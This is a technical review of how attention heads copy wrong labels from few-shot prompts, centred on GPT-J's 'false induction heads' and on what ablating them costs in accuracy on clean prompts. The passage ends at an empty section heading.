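# Removing attention heads that copy misleading context: how much it helps, and what it costs on clean prompts

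## Misleading examples, attention heads and ablation

A large language model continues the text it receives, and when that text contains mistakes, the model tends to make similar ones. Part of this imitation is carried out by attention heads, small units inside the model that read from earlier positions in the text. Researchers can switch off individual heads while the model runs, and switching off a well-chosen few makes some models harder to mislead. But a head that carries wrong information from the prompt into the answer may also carry correct information.

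The prompt below asks a model to sort objects into three categories. Every label in it is wrong in a consistent way: vegetables are labeled "sport", sports "animal", and animals "plant/vegetable".

```
Put each object in its category: plant/vegetable, sport or animal.
tomato: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
garlic: sport
tennis: animal
beet:
```

The true answer is "plant/vegetable". After reading many such lines, a model becomes more likely to write "sport", the label the prompt gives to other vegetables. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts in this format for a toy dataset, Unnatural, and found the same effect on ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

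### From prompt to answer

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers noticed it in GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. A demonstration is an example in the prompt, made up of an input and its label. A few-shot prompt has several demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt has none. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses "in-context learning" in a broader sense, and measures it by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th (a token is a word or a piece of one). Experiments on wrong labels concern the few-shot sense.

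Inside a transformer, the architecture behind these models, each token has a vector of numbers that travels upwards through the layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it; each one reads from it and adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then roughly

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_\ell + m_\ell ,$$

where each $o_\ell$ is the output of one attention head in the layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP, a block that processes each position on its own. Attention heads are therefore the only parts that move information from one position in the text to another. Whatever the model takes from "tomato: sport" when it completes "beet:" has to pass through one of them.

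A head at position $i$ looks back over the positions $j$ up to and including its own, and computes

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j , \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})} .$$

Here $x_j$ is the normalised residual stream at position $j$. The head computes the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$, both vectors of length $d$, from $x_i$ and $x_j$. The better they match, the larger the attention weight $a_{ij}$, and the weights add up to one. The value vector $W_V x_j$ carries the information that the head takes from position $j$, and $W_O$ turns the weighted mixture of value vectors into the vector that the head writes into position $i$. Suppose a head at the last colon of the beet prompt puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the two "sport" labels. Four fifths of the mixture then comes from those two positions, regardless of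 which label is correct for beets.

At the top of the network the model turns the last state into scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. It normalises $h_L$, the vector after the final layer $L$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding. The resulting scores are the logits, and a further step turns them into probabilities. Since all layers write into the same stream, a researcher can apply this last step early, to the state after any layer:

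$$\text{logits}^{\,\ell} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell) .$$

This method, called the logit lens, decodes an intermediate state as if it were the last one. If "plant/vegetable" scores higher than "sport" halfway through the network but lower at the end, the layers in between have reversed their order. The logit lens needs no extra training, but it does not work on every model. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it yields no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and that intermediate layers may represent a feature differently from the final one.

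Applying the same operation to a single head's output $o$ instead of $h_\ell$ shows how much that head raises or lowers each token's logit. A head that raises "sport" much more than "plant/vegetable" at the end of the beet prompt pushes directly towards the wrong answer. The lens misses indirect effects, because later layers also process the head's output and may amplify or cancel it.

### Heads that copy

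An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit. In a text containing "Mrs Dalloway", for example, a later "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely. The induction head relies on a head in another layer to make the earlier occurrence findable. Olsson and colleagues attributed in-context learning to this mechanism. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the mechanism appears abruptly during training.

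The word "beet" does not occur earlier in the beet prompt, so the model has to match by class instead of by word. A beet is like a tomato, so the label after "tomato" becomes relevant. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced this kind of matching in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration into the position of its label. At the query, heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. Halawi and colleagues use the term "false induction heads" for late-layer heads that copy wrong labels in this way.

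To learn whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove it and run the model again. The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the head's output $o$ with a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream while all other weights stay the same. Other methods substitute an average or borrowed output. A drop in performance means little by itself, since any damage might cause one, so careful researchers also ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) uses synthetic token sequences that a model can predict only by learning their structure from the context. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, and left a 3-billion-parameter model above chance but badly impaired. Zeroing the same number of other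 heads, chosen at random, had small or negligible effects.

### Fourteen datasets with false labels

Halawi and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in their labels. They used 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topic and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), and added Unnatural as a toy case. They tested eight pretrained models, ranging from Pythia-410M to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and three instruction-tuned versions. For each model and dataset they drew 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations each, or up to 20 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), which has a shorter context.

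Against prompts with correct labels they set prompts with false ones, produced by three different rules:

- Permuted labels shift every class to another class in a cycle, as in the beet prompt. All inputs of one class get the same wrong label within a prompt, so the errors form a coherent rule.
- Random labels come from a draw for each demonstration separately. Some are right by luck, about half of them in a two-class task.
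- Half-correct labels are true for half of the demonstrations and permuted for the other half.

Halawi and colleagues defend permutation, which may look artificial, by arguing that people often make systematic errors. For example, an inexperienced programmer might use the same wrong method name throughout a file.

Their measure is calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a model's overall bias toward one label. Suppose a model performs a two-class task with the labels "True" and "False", and assigns "True" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65 on four test inputs, of which only the first two are true. The model answers "True" every time, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, even though it ranks both true inputs above both false ones. Calibrated scoring counts an input as correct if the probability of its correct label is above that label's median over the dataset. The median for "True" is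 0.775, and the first two inputs are above it. The probabilities for "False" are 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35, with a median of 0.225, and the last two inputs are above it, so calibrated accuracy is 100%. With $k$ classes, the threshold is the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile instead of the median.

The correction is useful for studying what information reaches the output, and it makes results steadier across prompt wordings. But computing the threshold requires a balanced set of test inputs, which a user with a single question does not have, so calibrated figures are a poor estimate of how often a deployed model would err.

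### How far GPT-J followed the wrong labels

The main measure is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with incorrect ones. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the average gap at 40 demonstrations was 0.28 with permuted labels, 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 with half-correct labels. On most datasets the gap widened as the prompts grew longer. The 0.28 gap is the difference between an average calibrated accuracy of 65.5% with correct demonstrations and 37.4% with permuted ones. The equivalent gap was about 16 points for GPT-NeoX (61.7% against 45.2%) and 12 for GPT-2 XL (54.2% against 42.0%). GPT-J is therefore a favourable case for closing the gap, since it has the most accuracy to recover of the three.

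Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model copies the false labels or is merely confused by them. Tasks with more than two labels can, because a confused model would scatter its errors while a copying model would favour the one label that the permutation prescribes. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, Halawi and colleagues measured how often GPT-J chose the permuted label relative to random guessing. This permuted score rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and had doubled after 40. GPT-J came to choose the permuted label more often than the others, which suggests copying.

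A model that does this may not be making a mistake. In the beet prompt, "sport" could be a new name for vegetables, and a reader who accepted the renaming would also answer "sport". To test whether models treat permuted labels as a neutral renaming, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review task SST-2 with "A" and "B", and compared the two versions using the logit lens. Despite the false demonstrations, GPT-J's intermediate layers did better than chance with the real words, but not with the letters. The ordinary meaning of the words evidently competes with the demonstrated rule, at least in part of the network.

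### Newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021, and models have changed a lot since. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with correct and systematically flipped labels. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Task | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
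| ETHOS | hate speech | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| MNLI | inference | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| SNLI | inference | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| QQP | paraphrase | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| IMDB | sentiment | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| AG News | topic | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Average | | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

Eight flipped demonstrations lowered this model's accuracy by 26.5 points on average, close to the drop that 40 caused in GPT-J. The comparison is rough because Krishna Kumar used plain accuracy and left out answers that matched no label. On the two sentiment tasks, the model's accuracy fell to near chance because it followed the flipped labels about half the time and the meaning of the words otherwise.

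Misleading examples also affect large models. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B sort political texts using a codebook, a document that defines each category. They then changed labels in the demonstrations but left the codebook correct. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the model's weighted F1, an accuracy-like score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.806 to 0.430. It fell less on news reports of US protests (0.639 to 0.566) and on sentences from party platforms (0.570 to 0.543). The change apparently swapped a single pair of labels in each dataset ("assassination" and "terrorism" in the first), so the drops probably differ partly because the swapped labels were more common in some datasets than in others.

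Models fail more drastically when every label in the prompt is the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations all labelled with the opposite of the right answer, such as "cat" when the query described a dog. None got more than 12% of the dog descriptions right. The five smaller models managed only 51 to 70% with balanced labels, so most of them had little accuracy to lose, but Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to zero. Nonsense labels had a similar effect. With "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" in the label position, four models placed 42 to 67% of their probability on those five strings and less than 0.2% on "dog".

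*MIR-Bench* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It tested 15 models on inductive reasoning with 64 worked examples, some of them wrong. Performance fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples were wrong, and it was still decent when three quarters were wrong. Errors that follow no consistent rule are probably easier to ignore than permuted labels, which follow one. None of these studies covers the largest commercial models of 2026, so the claim that current models still follow wrong labels is based on evidence from open models of moderate size.

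### What a copying head is good for

The mechanism Gao and Gao describe works the same way whether or not the labels are true. Upper-layer heads match the query's class to one in the demonstrations and copy the label stored there, which gives the correct answer when the demonstrations are correct. Gao and Gao studied this with arbitrary labels, where the demonstrations are the model's only source for which label belongs to which class. Removing these heads could therefore also reduce accuracy when the demonstrations are correct.

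A label that looks wrong may be the one the user wants. In a further condition, Mishra and colleagues also changed the codebook, so that its definitions matched the demonstrations on the new meaning of the labels. Measured against the new meaning, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.793 on the Pakistani reports, compared with 0.392 when the demonstrations still followed the old meaning. An organisation that revises its categories needs the model to follow relabelled demonstrations, even though the same behaviour misleads the model in other settings.

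In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, Liu zeroed the heads that pushed most strongly towards the wrong label. The model stayed as misled as before, and its accuracy with balanced labels dropped. Yet copying the outputs of four heads from a run with balanced labels into the misled run restored 87.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. Heads can evidently carry enough information to correct an answer even if removing them doesn't remove the error. The result comes from one small model that was right only 56% of the time with balanced labels, and it may not hold for larger ones.

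How much removing heads harms performance on clean prompts also depends on what those prompts contain. A clean prompt, one without misleading content, may contain correct demonstrations, a helpful context such as a passage that includes the answer, or no context at all. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, compared such conditions with harmful context on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their illustration, accuracy is good with helpful context, reasonable with none and poor with harmful context. They treat performance without context as the safe baseline and hold that a safeguard should not let the model fall below it.

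The conditions test different things. With no context, there are no demonstrated labels to copy, so a drop in accuracy after ablation means that the heads also served some other purpose. With a helpful passage, the answer may appear only in the passage, and a model that can no longer retrieve it has to rely on what it learned in training. Results with correct demonstrations are harder to interpret, because demonstrations help much more on some tasks than on others. Eight correct demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 2 points on SST-2, where it scored 90% with none, and by 38 points on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions are duplicates. Even flipped demonstrations raised its QQP accuracy from 41% to 72%, presumably because they conveyed what kind of judgement the task required. An ablation that leaves accuracy on SST-2 intact is therefore weak evidence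 about a task that the model can learn only from its prompt.

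## How the heads that copy false labels are found

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, so there are 448 heads to search. Halawi and colleagues first examined whole layers to find how deep in the network the false labels take effect. They then compared attention heads with MLPs beyond that depth, and finally scored the heads one by one.

### The critical layers

"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to get predictions after every layer of 11 models, then computed calibrated accuracy at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was nearly the same whether the labels in the prompt were true or false. The two curves separated at a certain depth, after which accuracy tended to keep rising with correct demonstrations but declined in the later layers with permuted or random labels.

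The critical layers are those where the curves separate. Halawi and colleagues locate them by finding the first layer at which the accuracy gap reaches half of its final value. If a model ends with a gap of 0.28, its critical layer is the first one with a gap of at least 0.14. In GPT-J, the curves separated between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets, although the tasks ranged from film reviews to hate speech. They separated at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, and between layers 10 and 13 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX.

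The loss of accuracy after this point is called overthinking, a term from earlier research on networks that can stop before their last layer. It means only that an intermediate prediction is more accurate than the final one.

The logit lens gives some support to the idea that GPT-J has the right answer by layer 13 and then discards it. A probe, a separate classifier trained on the hidden states, can pick up information that the model never uses. The logit lens instead decodes with the model's own unembedding, so a correct reading lies along a direction that the model uses for its output. But the gap also opens at about the depth where the model starts to put probability on the permitted labels. Before that depth there is little for the lens to decode, which may be part of why the early curves look alike.

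Liu found a stronger version of the pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts in which every demonstration has the same wrong label. Accuracy on dog descriptions was nearly 100% when the model was decoded at layers 9 to 11, but had dropped to zero by layer 14. With balanced labels, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 49%, so the upper layers reduced it substantially even without a misleading prompt. The high accuracy in the middle layers may not show that the model recognised the animal, because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, and a constant bias towards "dog" in those layers would also give 100%. The GPT-J results use calibrated accuracy, which guards against such a bias, so they are more convincing on this point even though the effects are smaller.

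The late onset seen when all labels are wrong also occurs in prompts with only one corrupted demonstration. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the logit lens to such prompts and found that confidence in the correct rule and in the corrupted one emerged together, in late layers.

### Stopping the model early

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final state can be split at any layer $\ell$:

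$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} u_j ,$$

where $u_j$ is everything that layer $j$ adds through its heads and its MLP. Setting all the $u_j$ to zero leaves $h_\ell$. A logit-lens reading at layer $\ell$ is therefore exactly the output of a model whose later layers are switched off, and the measurement doubles as an intervention, known as early exit.

With permuted, random or half-correct labels, early exit gave higher average accuracy than the full model in all 11 models. The table shows how consistent the gain was across 16 datasets: the 14 real ones, Unnatural, and the version of SST-2 with the labels "A" and "B".

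| Model | Last layer kept | Datasets on which early exit did better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-2 XL | 36 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 of 16 |
| GPT-2 XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 of 16 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 of 16 |
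| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 of 16 |

Each of the lower rows is weak evidence on its own. If early exit and the full model were equally good, and the datasets independent, 11 or more wins out of 16 would still occur about one time in ten. The exit layer also differs from model to model, and if Halawi and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, the counts overstate the method's benefit. In Pythia-6.9B, the exit at layer 5 comes before the critical layer, at a depth where the labels in the prompt make little difference. The rows are more persuasive together, because early exit does better in all 11 models, with no clear dependence on size or instruction tuning.

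The counts also don't show how large the gains were. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its average accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Stopping GPT-NeoX after layer 32 changed its accuracy from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the standard error of 1.5 points.

The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for the film-review task, and accuracy with false labels rose and then fell in ten of them. All ten used labels that named the sentiment, such as "Positive" and "Negative" or "good" and "bad". Four formats showed no such effect, and their labels were "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or a number of stars. In the remaining format, with "liked" and "hated", the model did poorly even with correct labels. Overthinking also occurred with the labels "A" and "B", so it does not depend entirely on descriptive labels, although early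 exit did no better than chance with "A" and "B".

Zeroing the later layers is open to a technical objection. A network may have come to rely on the average output of those layers as a constant, and a model that loses the constant is in a state it never met in training. The logit lens also favours some words over others: in GPT-Neo-2.7B its average predictions differ from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* corrects for both problems by first passing the state through a learned translation,

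$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) ,$$

with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer. Training adjusts them so that the decoded probabilities match the model's own final probabilities on ordinary text. The translation never sees the correct labels of a classification task, so it cannot supply answers that the state lacks. With this lens the pattern also appeared in BLOOM-560M and in GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On SICK, an inference task with three labels, their accuracy with false labels peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance.

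Early exit is a blunt safeguard because it discards everything the later layers do, and on ordinary text each further layer tends to improve next-token prediction. Calibrated accuracy doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the permitted labels only with each other. A model stopped at layer 16 may rank "plant/vegetable" above "sport" but rank some unrelated word above both.

### Heads or MLPs

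Early exit removes a layer's heads and its MLP together. To separate their effects, Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the heads, or only the MLPs, in every layer after layer 16 of GPT-J, 30 of GPT-2 XL and 32 of GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy (%) over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Demonstrations | Full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late MLPs |
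|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.42 | 47.72 | 47.58 | 37.97 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.54 | 64.00 | 64.46 | 65.84 |
| GPT-2 XL | permuted | 41.97 | 44.63 | 46.09 | 42.88 |
| GPT-2 XL | correct | 54.19 | 53.68 | 54.09 | 52.47 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.19 | 46.06 | 44.44 | 44.78 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.68 | 62.15 | 60.86 | 56.78 |

In GPT-J, the heads account for nearly the whole effect. Removing them raised accuracy by 10.2 points with permuted labels and lowered it by 1.1 points with correct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two by 40%, from 28.1 to 16.9 points. Removing the late MLPs had almost no effect. GPT-2 XL gained 4.1 points when its late heads were removed, more than when its entire late layers were removed.

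In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads lowered accuracy with permuted labels instead of raising it, from 45.19% to 44.44%, though the change is too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that late heads cause overthinking therefore comes from GPT-J, with weaker support from GPT-2 XL. A smaller gap between accuracy with correct and permuted labels can also be misleading. Removing GPT-NeoX's late MLPs shrinks the gap from 16.5 to 12.0 points, a reduction of 27%, but only because accuracy with correct demonstrations drops by 4.9 points, while accuracy with permuted labels does not improve.

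Halawi and colleagues suggest that late heads matter so much in GPT-J because the network determines whether a demonstration is correct only after the critical layers. Late heads, which read the late states of earlier positions, would then be the first that can use this information. Halawi and colleagues' ablation is compatible with this explanation but does not test it. The mechanism Gao and Gao traced offers a simpler explanation, since a head that matches classes and copies labels needs to find the class of each demonstration but not whether the demonstration is correct.

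### Three properties of a false induction head

Halawi and colleagues define a false induction head by three properties. It is label-attending, meaning it concentrates its attention, from the end of the prompt, on the labels of earlier demonstrations. It is class-sensitive, meaning it attends more to the labels of inputs in the same class as the query. It is also label-promoting, meaning it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

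A head can have one property without the others. At the end of the beet prompt, a head that is only label-attending attends to "sport", "animal" and "plant/vegetable" alike. A head that is only class-sensitive may attend to the words "tomato" and "garlic" but not to the labels that follow them. A false induction head attends to the two "sport" labels and pushes the answer towards "sport".

The usual test for induction heads is stricter, because it requires the same token to recur. Researchers repeat a random sequence of tokens and measure a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a head as an induction head if this average exceeds 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 such heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters at a sequence length of 128. A random sequence has no classes,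 so the test cannot show whether a head would connect "beet" with "tomato". *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that behaviour on repeated random tokens is a useful but incomplete description of what a head does.

### The prefix-matching score

To find heads with the first two properties, Halawi and colleagues compute a prefix-matching score. Let the prompt contain demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a final input $x$, let $c(x)$ be the true class of an input, and let $K$ be the number of labels. With $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ for the attention that head $h$ pays from the final input to the label $y_i$, the score is

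$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i) .$$

The first sum is the attention to labels that follow inputs of the query's class, and the second is the attention to all other labels. For example, if there are three classes and a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the labels of same-class inputs and 0.10 on the other labels, its score is $0.30 - 0.10/2 = 0.25$.

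Dividing by $K-1$ makes heads without a class preference score about zero. A head that splits 0.60 of its attention evenly among the labels of three equally frequent classes scores $0.20 - 0.40/2 = 0$. The classes are rarely equally frequent in a single prompt. The beet prompt has two vegetables, two sports and one animal, so a head with 0.10 on each label would score $0.20 - 0.30/2 = 0.05$. Averaging over many prompts with evenly drawn classes removes the effect of these imbalances.

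Halawi and colleagues averaged each head's score over incorrect prompts from Unnatural, then added up the scores within each layer. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the sums stayed low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. This is only a correlation. Zeroing the late heads in GPT-NeoX did not make the model less easily misled, even though its scores also rose.

The causal test used the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and none of the 14 real datasets was used to select them. If the heads had been chosen by their behaviour on SST-2 and then tested on SST-2, part of the benefit might have come from fitting the choice to that dataset. The heads were instead scored on Unnatural, where attention is also easy to measure because each input is a word or two with an obvious class. Zeroing the five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average over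 the 14 datasets, so heads found with vegetables and sports evidently also matter for film reviews and news topics. However, this method may miss heads that match only longer inputs, such as pairs of sentences.

### Checking what the heads write

Attention shows where a head reads from but not what it does with the information, so the third property needs a separate test. Some heads attend to a word already in the context and lower its logit, and removing one of these could make a misled model more likely to repeat the false label.

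Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output on Unnatural and scored the head by how much more it raised the logit of the permuted label than that of the correct one. The five heads averaged 6.5, while 100 sets of five random heads averaged -0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41 between sets.

The direction of the effect is clear, but the figure of 6.5 logits overstates its size. A difference that large would change the odds between two labels by a factor of about 665. The check normalises each head's output on its own before decoding it, whereas the running model normalises the whole residual stream, of which one head's output is normally a small part. The comparison with random heads may also be too lenient. If those heads came from all layers, many were early ones, whose outputs the unembedding is less suited to decode, and random heads from the late layers alone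 would have been a stricter baseline.

### What an attention score can miss

The prefix-matching score ranks heads by which tokens they attend to, and a high-ranking head may contribute little to the answer. Even a ranking based on heads' outputs can disagree with a causal test. In Pythia-1B, Liu ranked heads by how strongly their outputs favoured the wrong label, and separately by how much of the right answer's probability was recovered when a head's output was replaced with its output from a run with balanced labels. The same head, in layer 10, ranked first both times, but the head ranked second by the output measure was not in the top eight on the causal test.

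Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, searched for heads by their causal effect from the start. They gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and asked for "3+3=". A model that follows the demonstrations answers 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, even when the expected answer was not among the demonstrated answers, so copying cannot explain the behaviour.

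Their method is path patching. They ran Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, on a prompt with ordinary sums and on one with shifted sums. Then they replaced one head's output in the shifted run with its output from the ordinary run, let the change travel only to a chosen target, such as the final logits, and recorded how far the answer moved back from 7 to 6. If $F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the effect is

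$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{shifted}}}{F_{\text{shifted}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}} .$$

If $F$ is 6 in the ordinary run and -4 in the shifted run, and replacing a head's output raises the shifted value to -1.3, then $r = 2.7/(-10)$, or -27%. At -100%, the model would be back to ordinary addition. The search has to be repeated for every head and target, whereas a single run gives the attention scores for all heads.

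Ten heads had a direct effect of more than 2% in either direction, including one at -27%. About six of the important heads attended to the answers of earlier sums, much as false induction heads attend to labels, but they did not copy those answers. One promoted the number after the ordinary result and another suppressed the ordinary result, so together they added one. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these heads with those from the ordinary run, accuracy on shifted sums fell from 86% to zero and accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had minimal effect. The original six heads also contributed when the demonstrations moved the answer letter of multiple-choice questions by one place, which is a permutation of labels. Some wrong labels may therefore reach the answer through heads that carry a rule for changing answers, which a search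 for copying heads would misdescribe or miss.

The second term of the prefix-matching score is also designed to exclude heads that attend to all labels regardless of class, which would score near zero. Liu objects that false induction heads cannot explain why models choose among nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", because the prompt contains no single label to copy. The excluded heads could produce this behaviour. The objection shows that false induction heads are not the only way labels can come to determine a model's output, but it does not affect the evidence about permuted labels.

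Misleading context that contains no demonstrations has no labels to score. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contribute most to carrying a user's stated opinion into the answer. None of the ten was among the seven heads, out of the model's 1,024, that met both standard criteria for induction heads: attending to the matching token and copying it. The ten heads also carried opinions that shared no words with the answer they implied. Researchers need other methods for misleading text without demonstrations, such as training a mask that selects which heads to switch off. Even when the context has demonstrations, they need a different score if only one of them is wrong.

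The formula's most important limitation for separating harmful heads from useful ones is that it doesn't account for whether a label is true. It uses the class of each input and the attention to each label, so if every label in the beet prompt were correct, a head with the same attention pattern would get the same score. Halawi and colleagues computed both the prefix-matching score and the label-promoting score on incorrect prompts, so neither score shows that the five heads respond specifically to false labels.

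## What removing five heads did to accuracy

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J may copy correct labels as well as false ones, so we need to know how removing them affects accuracy on prompts with either kind of label. Halawi and colleagues zeroed these heads and tested the model on all 14 datasets, and did the same with five heads chosen at random. The table gives the averages for the five highest-scoring heads.

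| Wrong labels in the prompt | Gap reduction (%) | Change in accuracy with correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 38.98 | -1.26 |
| Half-correct | 15.14 | -2.36 |
| Random | 31.47 | -1.58 |

The gap reduction is the percentage of the accuracy gap that removing the heads eliminates. At 100%, the model is as accurate with wrong demonstrations as with correct ones, and a negative value means the gap has widened. About 1% of GPT-J's heads seem to account for almost two fifths of the harm done by permuted labels, and removing them lowers accuracy by one or two points when the labels are correct.

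Removing the heads has the least effect when half the labels are correct, probably because a copying head passes on whatever labels it finds. If half of the vegetables in a prompt are labeled "sport" and the other half "plant/vegetable", a head that attends to all of them promotes both answers, so removing it also reduces support for the right one.

The last column of these results must be in percentage points, although the two captions describe it differently. The main-text caption calls it an absolute change and the appendix caption a percentage change, so a fall of 9.2 from an accuracy of 65% could mean either 9.2 points or 6.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, one answer changes accuracy by 0.1 points, so absolute changes on a two-class task are multiples of 0.1, whereas relative changes could take almost any value. On the two-class datasets ETHOS, TweetEval-Hate, MedQ-Pairs, MRPC and RTE,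 the appendix gives changes such as -6.00, -4.10, -4.90, 0.60 and 1.90, all multiples of 0.1.

### Results by dataset

With permuted labels, removing the selected heads reduced the gap more than removing random heads did on each of the eleven datasets below. The figures are gap reductions in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | inference | 95.16 | 4.84 |
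| MRPC | paraphrase | 62.20 | 23.17 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 54.56 | -7.94 |
| MedQ-Pairs | paraphrase (medical questions) | 36.61 | 9.82 |
| TweetEval-Feminist | stance on feminism | 34.53 | 5.86 |
| Financial Phrasebank | sentiment | 32.67 | 5.89 |
| AG News | topic | 32.34 | -11.06 |
| Poem Sentiment | sentiment | 30.76 | 4.68 |
| DBPedia | topic | 21.97 | -1.13 |
| ETHOS | hate speech | 20.90 | 5.97 |
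| TREC | type of question | 17.89 | 6.74 |

If the choice of heads made no difference, eleven wins out of eleven would happen about once in 2,000 tries. This is the best evidence that the heads chosen by prefix-matching score matter for following permuted labels, and the tasks are varied enough to rule out a peculiarity of one dataset. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the reductions are between 18% and 37% and RTE raises the average considerably.

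With half-correct labels, removing the five selected heads closed an average of 15% of the gap, but the results were much less consistent. Removal closed 89% of the gap on SST-2, 66% on Poem Sentiment and 47% on AG News. It widened the gap by 5% on ETHOS, 11% on TweetEval-Atheism (does a tweet support atheism?), 20% on the inference task SICK, 29% on TREC and 36% on TweetEval-Hate. On ETHOS, TweetEval-Atheism, SICK, TREC and MedQ-Pairs, removing five random heads gave a better result than removing the selected ones.

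In a two-class task, random labels are right about half of the time, so prompts with random labels are almost the same as prompts with half-correct labels. Removing the heads should therefore affect both similarly. On SST-2 it did, closing 101% and 89% of the gap. On MRPC, however, it closed 116% of the gap with random labels and 8% with half-correct ones, and on MedQ-Pairs it widened the gap by 29% in one case and closed 2% of it in the other. Differences this large between nearly identical conditions suggest that many of the individual figures are mostly noise.

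### Losses with correct demonstrations

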